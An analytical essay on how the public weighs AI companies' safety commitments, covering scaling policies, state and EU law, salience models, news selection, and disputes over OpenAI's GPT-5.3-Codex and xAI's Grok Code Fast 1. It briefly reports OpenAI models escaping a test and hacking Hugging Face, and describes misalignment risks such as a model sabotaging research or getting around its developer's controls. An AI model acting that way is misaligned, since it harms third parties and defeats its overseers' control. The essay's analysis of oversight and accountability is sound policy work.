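# Selective salience in public judgements of AI companies' safety commitments

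## What AI companies have promised, and in which documents

Selective salience is the habit of judging a company by its few most conspicuous commitments while giving little weight to others of comparable importance. The press and public, according to this claim, judge an AI company's safety record by a handful of dramatic promises and refusals, and miss quieter changes that may matter as much. Testing the claim first requires knowing what the companies have promised, which is much more than most news coverage mentions.

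The companies (chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Elon Musk's xAI) build general-purpose AI models. People in the field call the most capable of these "frontier" models. Researchers and governments worry that such a model could help someone make a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack with little human involvement, or escape the control of the people running it. Legislators moved slowly, and California's law on these dangers took effect only in January 2026, so for several years the public had to rely mostly on the companies' own assurances. These appeared in pledges to governments, policies on dangerous capabilities, rules for customers, statements of principle, contracts, and statements about who owns and funds the companies.

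### Pledges to governments

In July 2023 seven companies agreed to voluntary commitments brokered by the Biden administration. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight. Some are fairly concrete. The companies promised to have inside and outside experts attack their models to find faults before major releases ("red-teaming"), and to give only staff whose jobs require it access to unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Other commitments hardly constrain the companies. The eighth, for example, is to develop AI that helps with problems like cancer and climate change.

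The companies said they intended the pledges to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force. They did not say whose regulations would count, so it is hard to say when the pledges lapse. The document also does not say how a company may change a pledge, whether it must announce the change, or who checks compliance. On the day of the announcement, an Associated Press story published by PBS, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), pointed out the lack of an auditor. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) later did some of this checking in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, which scored sixteen companies on their public conduct. The average score was 52%.

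A more demanding set of commitments followed in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul. The UK government listed sixteen companies that had agreed to them, and a few more joined later. AGORA's archive copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), contains the full text. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to define in it the thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable. In the extreme case, a company would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. This is a pause commitment, meaning a promise to stop training or releasing models if the required safeguards are not in place.

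Companies that signed the Seoul text may change their approach, but they promised to say so publicly and give reasons. The requirement on outside checking is much weaker. A company has to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics or the public take part in assessing its adherence, so it could comply by answering "not at all". Nobody can fine a signatory for ignoring any part of the text.

### Scaling policies

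The frameworks that companies promised in Seoul are scaling policies, which companies also call frontier safety frameworks. They are published rules that tie dangerous model capabilities to required safeguards. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

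A scaling policy is a chain of if-then rules. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is one example, and biological weapons are the easiest case to follow.

The chain starts with a *capability threshold*, which describes what a model must be able to do before the company treats it as dangerous. OpenAI has two, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches "High" when it can give a novice with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools of 2021 could. It reaches "Critical" when it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or when it can run the whole engineering process for a regulated agent without a human, given the right laboratory equipment.

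To find out whether a model has crossed a threshold, the company runs an *evaluation*, typically before release and often during training and after release. Careless tests often miss some of what a model can do. If a test underestimates the model, the company may not learn that it has crossed a threshold, and so may not take the steps the policy requires at that point. METR found that seven of the twelve policies commit the company to drawing out a model's full capabilities when testing.

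Crossing the threshold triggers a *required safeguard*. Some safeguards are security measures, which keep thieves from copying the model's weights. Others are deployment measures, such as limits on who gets access or filters that block dangerous requests. OpenAI's policy requires a model at High to have security controls during development and safeguards against misuse before deployment. It requires a model at Critical to have safeguards during development too, even if the company never plans to release it.

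Last comes the *consequence if the safeguard is missing*. OpenAI says it will not deploy a model at High until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. This is the part of a scaling policy that can cost a company the most, and several companies leave some or all of it out. In METR's count nine of the twelve policies had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI had none for halting development, although all four had signed the Seoul text, and Cohere had none for halting deployment either. All twelve, on the other hand, had a procedure for updating the policy. (The count predates February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its central pause commitment.)

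The company makes the judgement at every step. It sets the threshold, runs or commissions the test, decides whether the safeguard is good enough, and can rewrite the policy. Even a numerical threshold is open to interpretation. Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which draws on the records of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, describes a rule that xAI published in August 2025. Under the rule, xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later the company released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI said the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. Outsiders disputed that reading, but no outside body had the authority to settle the question before the release.

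### Usage policies, principles, contracts and ownership

A usage policy is a company's set of rules on what customers may do with its models. Anthropic's, for example, forbids using its Claude models to develop weapons. A company can change its policy alone. Anyone can read the current text and compare it with an old copy, but usually only the company and the customer know whether the company enforces a rule against that customer.

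Published principles are even less binding. The best-known example is OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which said that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building human-level AI before OpenAI did, the company would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A company can change or withdraw such a statement at any time without announcing it. Compliance is also hard to check, because the triggering conditions are so vague that two honest readers could disagree about whether they had been met.

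Two parties write a customer contract, neither can change it alone, and a court can enforce it, but the public rarely sees the terms. In 2025 the US Department of Defense made agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A company's red lines, the uses it says it will refuse to any customer, take practical effect in contracts of this kind. The most disputed red lines concern domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A company can announce a red line in a blog post and then agree to contract wording that is stricter or looser, and an outsider who has only the post cannot tell which.

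Companies also make promises about who may fund them, how much profit investors may take, and who controls the board. In 2019, OpenAI told the public that it would cap its first investors' returns at one hundred times their stake. Changing a promise written into a company's legal charter takes a formal procedure and sometimes the consent of other parties, but nothing prevents a company from abandoning one that an executive made in an interview or a memo. Private companies also have few duties to tell the public who their investors are.

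### What the law now enforces

Three US states have turned part of this into law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, came first and has applied since 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", defined as companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue (affiliates included) that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a company must write, publish and comply with a framework covering ten topics, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the security of model weights. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within thirty days. Only the state attorney general can sue for a penalty, which can be up to $1 million per violation.

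SB 53 requires a company to describe how it approaches thresholds and safeguards, but a cautious description and a permissive one both satisfy the requirement. The law therefore gives legal force to adherence (how far a company does what its commitments say) but leaves strength (how much those commitments would constrain it) almost entirely to the company. A company may also weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the change and its reasons.

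According to Gallagher, shortly before SB 53 took effect Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law, and kept its better-known scaling policy as a voluntary document. The framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. On that account, the policy California can enforce is thinner than the one journalists and researchers discuss. But SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith, and an attorney general could try to use that clause against a company that claimed to follow its voluntary policy and did not.

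Gallagher regards the arrangement as hollow and compares the $1 million maximum penalty with OpenAI's valuation of $730 billion. Defenders reply that the technology changes too fast for legislators to write good technical standards. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for that reason, and Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, present SB 53 as a way of gathering evidence for later laws. Both sides can be right, because a law that forces companies to publish their rules helps people compare those rules but does little to show whether they are any good.

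SB 53 does much less to secure the other kinds of commitment. When a company releases a new frontier model, it must publish any "generally applicable" restrictions on use, which brings part of the usage policy into a legally required document. But the thirty-day rule on changes covers only the framework, so a company can change its usage policy between releases without triggering the rule, and an exemption for a single customer is not a generally applicable restriction. The law covers government work even less. It excludes lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A company could therefore remove a red line on surveillance from a defence contract without breaching SB 53.

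SB 53's duty to report accidents is also narrow. A company has fifteen days to report a "critical safety incident", but the categories for theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model include only incidents that cause death or bodily injury. In 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The law did not cover the incident, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, then asked California to strengthen it, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

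New York's law will apply from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, as the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) records. The text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's duties to publish a framework, comply with it and justify changes within thirty days. It differs in a few places that matter:

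- Companies have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident.
- The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.
- A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services runs the scheme and can make further rules.
- A privately held developer must give that office a list of everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or did so in the previous five years. For a publicly traded company the threshold is 50%.

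The ownership list is the closest either state comes to checking what companies say about their investors, and it will reveal much less about a company once its shares trade on an exchange. Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026), requires frameworks and yearly independent audits. SB 53 does not require such audits. Congress could still override all three laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years, and SB 53 yields to any federal law that preempts it.

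The European Union's AI Act places duties on every provider of general-purpose models, and the voluntary Code of Practice shows providers one way to meet them. Companies that sign the code get simpler treatment. The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Commission will focus on whether signatories adhere to the code. Companies that decline must prove by other means that they comply with the Act. The code also sets some requirements on content, which California does not. Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk for their models, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached.

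The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission scheduled enforcement to begin in August 2026 for new models and August 2027 for models already on the market. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists demands for information, access to a model and recalls among the Commission's tools. Under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

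## What selective salience is and how it arises

Selective salience is a fault in the weights people give to an AI company's many commitments when they form an overall opinion of the company. Every commitment gets a weight, even if that weight is zero.

The term applies only when the neglected commitments are about as important as the conspicuous ones. Somebody who cares about a company's refusal to build autonomous weapons, and not at all about its promise to develop AI that helps with climate change, may simply have sensible priorities. To show selective salience, a critic needs a measure of importance that does not depend on press coverage. One option is to ask people, before naming any company, how much a pause commitment should count relative to a red line on surveillance, and then check whether their verdicts follow those weights. This can show only that their verdicts are inconsistent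 with their own standards. The other option is to estimate how much harm each commitment would prevent if the company kept it. That could show that a verdict was wrong, but specialists disagree about such estimates.

### Telling it apart from similar faults

Suppose Ana thinks highly of a company because it turned down a military demand. The same company has weakened its pause commitment, and her opinion has not changed. Selective salience would explain this, but so would several other things.

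Ana may not know about the change, which we can test by telling her. If her opinion drops and stays down, the problem was ignorance. If she says she read about it at the time, or her opinion soon drifts back up, the problem is how she weighs what she knows. The two problems often occur together. If Ana doesn't know about the change because no newspaper she reads covered it, selective salience among editors may have caused her ignorance.

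She may also be ignoring the pause policy on purpose. Economists call this rational inattention. Reading takes time, so people attend to what serves their goals. *Salience* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2022), a review of research on attention and economic choice, classes this as "top-down" attention because goals direct it. If Ana is looking for a job and her one firm condition is that she won't work on weapons, she can reasonably skip the pause policy. Suppose she then joins a government panel on catastrophic risk. If her inattention was rational, she would start reading pause policies. If she still thinks only about the military refusal, salience is the better explanation.

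Under the halo effect, a good impression of one trait spreads to unrelated traits. One test for it is to ask Ana to grade the company's funding promises separately. A halo would lead her to grade them highly without evidence. In a pure case of selective salience, she might grade them accurately, at 3 out of 10, and then leave them out of her overall verdict.

Partisan judgement depends on who made the promise. If Ana's verdict flips when she sees the same record under a rival company's name, loyalty is driving it. In *The Influence of Partisanship on Assessments of Promise Fulfillment and Accountability*, Bonilla studied a similar question among voters, using two survey experiments on immigration and human trafficking to test whether partisanship affects how people assess politicians' promises. With AI companies, the loyalty could be to the company itself or to a political party that has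 praised or attacked it.

### The salience model

People sometimes notice things that have nothing to do with their goals. Somebody who is only looking for a drink at a party still notices a red jacket among black tuxedos. Psychologists call this "bottom-up" attention, and Bordalo and colleagues trace it to one or more of three properties of the thing noticed: contrast with its surroundings, surprise compared with what the person remembers, and prominence, which means that it is placed where people will see it or that they have had it in mind recently. A headline pledge (a commitment or refusal that is simple, dramatic and widely reported) can easily have all three.

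Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2013), in *Salience and Consumer Choice*, turned contrast into a model of how shoppers compare goods on attributes such as quality and price. An attribute of a good draws attention when it is far from the average for the goods on offer. The formula they often use, mainly because it is easy to work with, is:

salience = |a − m| / (a + m)

Here *a* is the good's score on the attribute and *m* is the average score. Salience rises as the score moves away from the average. The same gap also counts for more when the scores are low, just as a $100 difference is more noticeable between laptops priced around $400 than around $1,000.

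The same arithmetic works for companies. Take two invented ones, scored out of ten on three matters that an outside judge considers equally important.

| | Company A | Company B | Average | Salience for A | Salience for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a military demand | 9 | 1 | 5 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| Pause policy | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Funding | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The military demand stands out most for both companies. B's capitulation stands out more than A's refusal because B's score is low, even though both scores are four points from the average. Funding has no salience because both companies do badly on it, so neither stands out.

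In the model, people then give less weight to the less salient attributes. In one version, they multiply the weight of the second most salient attribute by a number δ between 0 and 1, multiply the weight of the next by δ squared, and rescale the weights to add up to one. With δ = 0.5, the weights are 57%, 29% and 14%. This raises A's overall score from 5.3 under equal weights to 6.7, and lowers B's from 2.3 to 1.9.

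Ignoring funding is reasonable for someone who only has to choose between A and B, since the two companies tie on it and A wins under either set of weights. The distortion matters when someone has to judge whether A is safe enough. If the pass mark is 6, A fails under equal weights but passes under weights based on salience.

The model also has an implication for policies that companies weaken together, although this is an inference from the formula, which Bordalo and colleagues did not design for safety commitments. Suppose A cuts its pause policy from 4 to 1 while B stays at 3. The average falls to 2, and the salience of A's pause policy rises to 0.33, above that of its military refusal. A's perceived score falls from 6.7 to 3.6, whereas under equal weights it falls by only one point, from 5.3 to 4.3.

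Now suppose B also retreats to 1. Both companies are then at the average, so the pause policy has no salience and A's perceived score stays at about 6, even though A has made the same concession in both cases. A retreat that all companies make at once is hard to notice because it creates little contrast.

This inference doesn't always hold, because people are also surprised by scores that differ from the level they remember. Anyone who remembers that pause policies used to average 3.5 would find a score of 1 startling (its salience would be 0.56), even if every company had moved. A joint retreat is therefore missed mainly by people who never knew the old policies well, who are probably most of the public.

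Prominence also distorts the judgements of people who don't know that a commitment has changed. In the model, a person only sometimes recalls an attribute that is out of sight, and when she does, she fills in its usual value because she can't see the current one. A reader who missed the weakening of a pause policy therefore either doesn't think about the policy or remembers the old version and gives the company credit for it. In both cases, the change doesn't affect her verdict. Such a change is a quiet concession, meaning a weakening that draws little public response, whether or not the company disclosed it.

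Some of the best evidence for the role of contrast in the model comes from gambles. When people choose between a 33% chance of $2,500 and a 34% chance of $2,400, offered as two separate lotteries, they tend to take the larger prize. If the lotteries are instead linked so that they pay out together, except for a 1% case in which the safer one pays $2,400 and the riskier one pays nothing, that case stands out and people switch to the safer lottery. The chance of each prize is the same in both versions. Bordalo and colleagues cite several experiments that found this pattern.

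In a rival model by Kőszegi and Szeidl, people overweight whichever attribute varies most across the options, while in another, by Bushong and colleagues, they underweight it. Each model has some experimental support. Bordalo and colleagues also note that learning can reduce distraction. An experienced driver, for example, is not distracted by a pedestrian appearing on the pavement. Specialists who read scaling policies for a living may likewise be much less prone to selective salience than the general public. The salience model is most useful for showing how neglect could arise. We can't use it to estimate how large the neglect is for AI companies, since nobody has measured δ for safety commitments.

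### What newsrooms select

Most people learn about AI companies from the news, so editors are the first to choose what the public hears. The best evidence on how editors choose concerns coverage of natural disasters.

In May 1999 a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people. On the same day a student shot six classmates at a high school near Atlanta. The American television networks covered the shooting but not the storm, and the US government gave the storm's victims no aid. About a year earlier, a similar storm had struck India when there was less competing news. The networks covered it, the US ambassador declared it a disaster, and its victims received American aid.

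Eisensee and Strömberg, in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, tested whether this was a pattern, using 5,212 disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. The networks covered about 10% of them, and the main US relief office responded to 19%. Worse disasters attract more coverage and more relief, so a correlation between the two would not prove much. Eisensee and Strömberg therefore used two things that change coverage without changing need. One was the Olympic Games. The other was a measure they called news pressure, the number of minutes a broadcast gives to its top three stories, averaged over the forty days after the disaster.

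When the top stories took up an extra 2.4 minutes, the chance of coverage fell by 4 percentage points and the chance of relief by 3. The Olympics had effects of similar size. For disasters that might or might not have made the news, Eisensee and Strömberg estimated that coverage raised the chance of relief by about 68 points, with a standard error of 25. Across all disasters the average effect was probably no more than 16 points, since officials would have helped after the worst ones anyway.

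They also found large differences in which disasters make the news. For every person killed by a volcano, a drought has to kill 40,000 people to have the same chance of coverage. When the number of people killed rose tenfold, coverage and relief both became about 10 percentage points more likely. When the number affected rose tenfold, relief again became about 10 points more likely, but coverage became only 3 points more likely.

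The pattern extends beyond old American television. Fetzer and Garg (2025) examined 135 million articles, going back to 2016, from 466 news sources in 123 countries. Coverage was heavily skewed towards earthquakes, accidents and wildfires, while floods, droughts and extreme temperatures received less.

The crowding-out effect probably applies well to AI companies, because it is strongest for borderline stories and a revision to a long policy document is usually one. The sizes of the effects don't carry over, because Eisensee and Strömberg studied broadcasts of fixed length, whereas a website can always publish another article, even if few people read it. The comparison between volcanoes and droughts applies even less closely. It suggests that sudden events get more coverage than gradual ones, but a company can revise a policy in an afternoon, and only the consequences are gradual.

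### What readers remember and hold against a company

People are likely to remember the headline pledge better than policy revisions. Bordalo and colleagues argue that people recall what they have met often, and that doing so interferes with recalling rarer things. Of the disasters that made the news in Eisensee and Strömberg's data, 85% got coverage on only one day. If policy revisions get similarly brief coverage, a reader sees one story about the revision but reads about the dramatic refusal again whenever a reporter needs background on the company.

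There is more research on how much a kept or broken promise counts once people know about it, most of it on election pledges. For *Asymmetric Accountability*, Naurin, Soroka and Markwat (2019) ran two online survey experiments, with 13,000 and 10,000 respondents, at the beginning and in the middle of a government's term. They showed respondents real pledges and compared how kept and broken ones affected opinions of the government. Broken pledges often had a larger effect. Keeping a pledge could even reduce overall support, because it put off the government's opponents more than it pleased its supporters.

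If broken promises weigh more than kept ones, the public should punish a company that drops its pause commitment more than it rewards one that holds a red line, but only if people hear about the dropped commitment. Respondents in the experiments learned about the broken pledges from the researchers, whereas ordinary readers have to come across them. The experiments don't show whether the public would notice a dropped commitment, so they don't necessarily contradict the claim about AI companies. The asymmetry also gives companies a motive to keep it quiet when they drop one.

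The other half of the finding is harder to explain away. If people give little credit for kept promises, a prominent pledge should earn a company little goodwill. Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models is a chance to test this prediction.

Smaller studies suggest that reactions also depend on who is judging. For *Do Election Pledges Matter?* (2025), Bytzek, Dupont and colleagues surveyed 841 people twice and, between the surveys, told some of them about kept or broken pledges. Kept pledges raised trust in the government and broken ones lowered it, but only among people who were already satisfied with the government or who thought pledge-keeping was relevant. Markwat's dissertation, *Pledge-based accountability* (2021), concludes that most voters want governments to keep their promises but care more about getting decisions they agree with. On that evidence,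 someone who opposes military AI may praise a company's refusal because they like the outcome, and would have praised it just as much without a prior promise.

People also have a broad idea of what counts as a promise. *When Is A Pledge A Pledge?* (2021) reports three experiments with about 6,000 people in the United States, Britain and Denmark. Respondents treated a statement as a promise if it seemed sincere and realistic, whether or not anyone could check it. A vague but sincere statement by a chief executive could therefore impress the public as much as a testable rule in a scaling policy.

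This applies only partly to AI companies. Voters have long-standing party loyalties and a regular chance to remove a government. Most people have much weaker views about AI companies, and the most they can do as customers is switch products. As a result, people may react less strongly to any broken promise, especially if they don't follow AI safety.

### What companies time and word on purpose

Editors and readers can neglect a concession without any help from the company, so neglect alone is not evidence that the company planned it. Companies can also encourage this neglect, and researchers have studied two ways of doing so: releasing bad news on a day when it will get less attention, and choosing which facts to publish.

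In the standard study of timing, *Investor Inattention and Friday Earnings Announcements*, DellaVigna and Pollet (2008) compared 8,166 earnings announcements made on Fridays with 135,417 made on other weekdays. They proposed that investors are thinking about the weekend on Fridays and react late. Share prices' immediate response was 15% smaller on Fridays, their delayed response was 70% larger, and trading volume was 8% lower. A manager who cares about the short-term share price therefore has a reason to save bad news for Friday, and earnings news does tend to be worse on that day.

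Later work casts doubt on that result. Vedrashko (2016), in *Are Friday Announcements Special?*, describes work with Michaely and Rubin on five types of corporate announcement. Firms that sometimes announce on Fridays got a weaker response from investors on every day of the week. When the three compared Fridays with other days for only those firms, the difference disappeared. On this account, the Friday effect comes from the kind of firm that announces on Fridays, and investors are as attentive then as on other days.

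Other researchers have come down on both sides:

- *The five-day workweek system and investor inattention* (2017) supports the original explanation. When South Korea's financial sector stopped working Saturdays in 2002, the immediate response to Friday earnings news weakened and the delayed response grew.
- Chapple, Duong and Truong (2021), in *Are Friday announcements special in a continuous disclosure environment?*, found no Friday inattention in Australia, and credit its continuous-disclosure regime. They also report that the American effect survives the correction for selection, but only for earnings.
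- Michaely, Rubin and Vedrashko (2016), in *Further evidence on the strategic timing of earnings news*, found that the worst earnings news comes out on Friday evenings, and that insider trading in the direction of the news follows. They read this as deliberate.

Managers may well believe they can bury earnings news by releasing it late on a Friday, even if this doesn't work. Simmons (2014), writing for Stanford's business school, reports on a working paper which found that it doesn't.

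Share prices are a poor guide to public opinion, because traders have money at stake and eventually catch up, whereas a newspaper reader who misses a policy change may never hear of it again. A study of drug-safety alerts is closer to the case of AI companies, because it measured public attention directly. According to the abstract, which Marginal Revolution's *Release Bad News on a Friday* (2019) reproduces, alerts issued on Fridays received 34% fewer shares on social media and appeared in 23% to 66% fewer news articles. Vedrashko's objection could apply here too, if regulators tend to leave less serious alerts until Friday.

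AI companies have more freedom over when to publish revisions than firms have over when to report quarterly results. Even SB 53's thirty-day limit leaves them room to pick a busy news day. But a company that publishes on a Friday may simply have finished the document that week. A critic would need a pattern over many revisions, or internal documents, to infer intent.

A company can also create the distraction itself. Bordalo and colleagues cite a study of Donald Trump's tweets during the Mueller investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 election. After bad news from the investigation, Trump tweeted about unrelated topics such as China or jobs, and even centrist and left-leaning outlets followed the new topic. An AI company could in principle announce a dramatic safety measure in the same week as a concession. Even if the announcement were entirely true, it would draw attention away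 from the concession.

The most careful evidence on wording comes from environmental reporting. In *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, a working paper they later published with Yanhua Zhou, Marquis and Toffel studied 4,750 public companies in 45 countries from 2004 to 2007. They defined selective disclosure as revealing relatively harmless indicators to obscure a worse overall record. To measure it, they took the share of its indicators that a company disclosed and subtracted the share of its environmental damage that those indicators covered. A positive score means the company looks more open than it is. For example, a railway company that emits 27 pollutants and publishes figures for 22 of them has disclosed 81% of its indicators. If those 22 cause only 51% of its environmental damage, its score is 0.81 − 0.51, or 0.30.

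Marquis and Toffel found that companies that did more environmental damage were less selective in what they disclosed. A company one standard deviation worse on environmental damage scored about 0.1 lower on the selectivity measure, nearly half a standard deviation. The link was stronger in countries with more environmental groups and better-protected civil liberties. They conclude that scrutiny deters selective disclosure because heavy polluters expect to get caught.

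The practice was also less common than talk of "greenwashing" might suggest. Companies listed on a foreign stock exchange averaged −0.106 and other companies −0.051. Both averages are negative, so the typical company in each group disclosed slightly more of its serious damage than a simple count of indicators would imply.

This gives some reason for optimism about AI companies, since the leading ones attract a lot of scrutiny. However, Marquis and Toffel measured whether companies published information, and an AI company can publish a weakened policy in full and still benefit if nobody reads it. Marquis and Toffel could also rely on Trucost, a research firm that estimated the cost of the damage from each pollutant. No comparable estimates exist for pause commitments or red lines, so anyone calculating the same score for an AI company would have to choose the weights first.

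## When a changed or unmet commitment counts as broken

Critics often accuse an AI company of breaking a promise when it has done something else, such as rewriting the promise or reading it narrowly. California's SB 53 makes a similar distinction, penalising a company that violates its safety framework but letting it weaken the framework openly. The distinction also matters for judging companies, because someone who treats every disappointment as a broken promise can't tell an unreliable company from one that promises little and keeps its word.

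At least five things get called a broken promise:

| | What happens | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | The company's conduct contradicts a commitment while the text is in force | Find the text that applied on the day and compare it with what the company did |
| Downward revision | The company weakens the text before anything triggers the commitment | Check whether the new text came out before the triggering event |
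| Contested reading | The company and its critics disagree about what the text requires | Ask how careful readers understood the text before the dispute |
| Lapse | The company stops acting on a commitment without withdrawing it | Look for a team, budget or deadline that still belongs to it |
| Parallel document | The company publishes a second text on the same subject with weaker terms | Compare the two clause by clause and find out which one is enforceable |

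The test for a downward revision only compares dates, but it relies on the company's own judgement, because a company usually decides for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold. When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, it had not said that any of its models required a pause, so on the public record this was a revision. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's policy, wrote that the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though according to Gallagher, he doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result. If a company did give in to that pressure, it would have committed a breach, but outsiders would see only a revision.

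### Contested reading: GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first of its models that it rated "High" for cybersecurity. In the accompanying safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold but couldn't rule it out.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the same kinds of security controls and misuse safeguards for a model rated High on cybersecurity as for one rated High on biology. For "large-scale internal deployment" of such a cybersecurity model, it also requires safeguards against misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by sabotaging research. A model that is good at hacking might get around OpenAI's own controls when used inside the company.

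The Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating California's SB 53 by deploying GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards. OpenAI replied that it needs those safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It believes the model lacks that ability. A spokesperson said the company was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

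Both sides can cite the text. The list of required safeguards has no condition about autonomy. But the next column of the same table describes the risks behind the requirements, and its passage about models bypassing OpenAI's controls begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". OpenAI reads this condition as applying to the safeguard as well as to the risk.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong from April 2025, predates anyone having a stake in how the framework was read, and it partly supports both sides. It said that High cyber capability would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment, and called cyber the only category that clearly did so. It also described the role of autonomy as confusing and said that it might turn out to be the crucial trigger. The ambiguity had therefore been noticed before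 2026. After the release, though, several outsiders rejected OpenAI's defence. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him, and Gallagher reports that the AI writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler came to the same conclusion.

The critics probably have the better reading. Under the framework, OpenAI can show that it has dealt with misalignment in several ways, including by showing that the model can't carry out tasks autonomously. That option would be close to pointless if the requirement applied only to autonomous models.

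The two readings also differ on the burden of proof. On the critics' reading, OpenAI has to give evidence that the model lacks autonomy, while on OpenAI's reading it can go ahead as long as it has no good evidence of autonomy. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it has no "robust evaluations" for long-range autonomy and relies on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a test of work at a computer's command line.

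The other evidence in the card is mixed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still producing new results after tens of hours of work. The security company Irregular found that the model solved none of the challenges in a test of multi-stage cyber operations. OpenAI was cautious in judging the model's hacking ability because it couldn't rule out danger, but it didn't apply the same caution to autonomy.

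OpenAI was monitoring its staff's use of the model, but it conceded that the monitoring was asynchronous, so this monitoring could not prevent harm in the way an adequate safeguards report would require. If the critics are right about the text, OpenAI probably broke its commitment, unless it could have proved that the model lacked autonomy.

OpenAI could have avoided most of this by changing the wording first. If it had published its interpretation in January, critics could have called it a downward revision (OpenAI would have called it a clarification), and SB 53 would have required only the new text and a justification. Instead, OpenAI announced its "intended meaning" in a system card note on the day of release and said it would make the framework more explicit later. The meaning of these ratings has become more important since then. OpenAI now rates GPT-5.6 Cyber as High and GPT-6 Cyber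 as Critical in *Cybersecurity checks*, a page for developers.

### Breach or exemption: Grok Code Fast 1

xAI's rule was much simpler than OpenAI's. The company's condition for deploying a system was "maintaining a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK", as the LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes it. MASK works by first establishing what a model consistently gives as its belief, and then counting how often it contradicts that belief. Grok Code Fast 1, the coding model that xAI released a week after publishing the rule, exceeded the limit with a score of 71.9%.

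xAI reported the score in its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025). It wrote that the results "do not currently pose serious concerns" because the model was intended for coding and xAI didn't expect it to be widely used as a general assistant. This argument would excuse xAI only if the rule made an exception for bad scores that xAI considered harmless, and the rule as quoted contains no such exception. The card doesn't mention the 50% limit.

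xAI's argument also conflicts with another passage in the card. Explaining why it ran the same test as on its general-purpose model Grok 4, xAI wrote that people can use Grok Code Fast 1 as a general-purpose chat model too. That was a good reason to run the test, and it's also a reason to take the result seriously. Gallagher adds that the risk of losing control of a model is arguably greater when it acts on a computer than when it only chats.

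This is the clearest breach among the cases here, though it may not have been very harmful. The LessWrong post that quotes the rule argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. If so, the commitment was weak, and xAI still failed to keep it. The breach would greatly lower xAI's score on a scorecard that measured only adherence, but it might not affect the score at all on one that measured only the strength of commitments.

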